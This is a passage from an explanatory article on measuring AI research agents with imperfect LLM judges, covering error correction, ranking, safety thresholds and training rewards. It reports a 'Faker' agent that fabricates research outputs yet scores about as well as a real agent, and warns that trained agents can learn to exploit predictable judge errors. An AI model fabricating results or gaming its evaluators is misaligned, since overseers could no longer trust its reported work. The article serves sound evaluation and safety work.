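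This judge was unusually poor, and a *J* of 0.75 would magnify mistakes much less. For any ranking, though, it makes sense to follow Fiedler's advice to estimate *J* separately for each agent, report its uncertainty, and make weaker claims when the values are low or differ between agents. When two agents rank closely, experts should audit the same tasks for both.

On some leaderboards, the choice of each new comparison depends on earlier results, which breaks the usual assumption of independent sampling. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the method to that case. Evaluators still have to choose how much text-only work should count, and a different weight can reverse the order of two agents.

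### Estimating an agent's ability

Weights based on a laboratory's own work are better than a pooled average for estimating how much of its research an agent can do, but they may make the estimate much less precise. In the opening example, if the judge's error rates are known and the executable tests are perfect, the text-only score has a standard error of √(0.444/20), or 15 points. With a weight of 70% on the text-only tasks, the overall score has a standard error of 10.5 points, compared with about 5 for the pooled average.

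To narrow the interval, the builders would need more text-only tasks, since extra executable ones would hardly help. Until then, they could report 49%, give or take 21 points, alongside the two separate scores and their weights, so that readers whose research has a different mix of tasks could recalculate the total.

### Supporting a safety decision

In safety decisions, false fails are the more dangerous error when a developer needs to know whether an agent could automate AI research, because they make the agent look less capable than it is. False passes are more dangerous when someone plans to rely on the agent's safety research. Averaging scores across abilities can also hide a dangerous strength behind an unrelated weakness, so each ability needs its own threshold.

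The decision should account for the least favourable plausible error rates. If the judge's specificity could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, the agent's success rate could be as high as 47%, the top of the earlier range, so we can't conclude that it is below 45%, although the 40% estimate alone would suggest that.

A judge that reports no failures gives especially weak evidence of safety. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a result for an AI agent that handles transactions, from a judge with a record of catching only about a fifth of known failure patterns. Suppose a judge finds no failures in 300 runs. If it catches every failure, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If it catches a fifth of them, the limit is about 5%. Without independent evidence of how many it catches, the result sets no useful limit.

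### Supplying a reward for training

A statistical correction adjusts an average, but training rewards or penalises individual attempts. Subtracting 10 points from every reward would not identify which of the agent's results were wrong. Peng and colleagues warn that when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, its errors can affect behaviour, particularly errors on important criteria.

Random errors in a judge's scores weaken the training signal, and an agent can learn to exploit predictable ones. Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker that invents research outputs without doing the work. It scored 25.4% on the harder set of end-to-end tasks and 39.2% on the easier set, compared with 21.0% and 34.9% for an agent running on o3 that could carry out the research. These differences are within the margin of error, but Faker also cost less than half as much per task. Training on such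 scores could easily have rewarded fabrication.

Ai2 has since adopted a stricter judge that penalises fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably, and has rescored the agents on its leaderboard. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* still quoted Faker's score of 25.4% in September 2026. That figure probably comes from the old judge, so it may not be comparable with the newer scores reported alongside it.

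For training on runnable tasks, the best reward usually requires both a successful run and a sound method, because this makes false passes rare. For text-only tasks, experts need to audit the agent's latest work repeatedly, because an audit from the start of training may be out of date once the agent has learned what the judge accepts.
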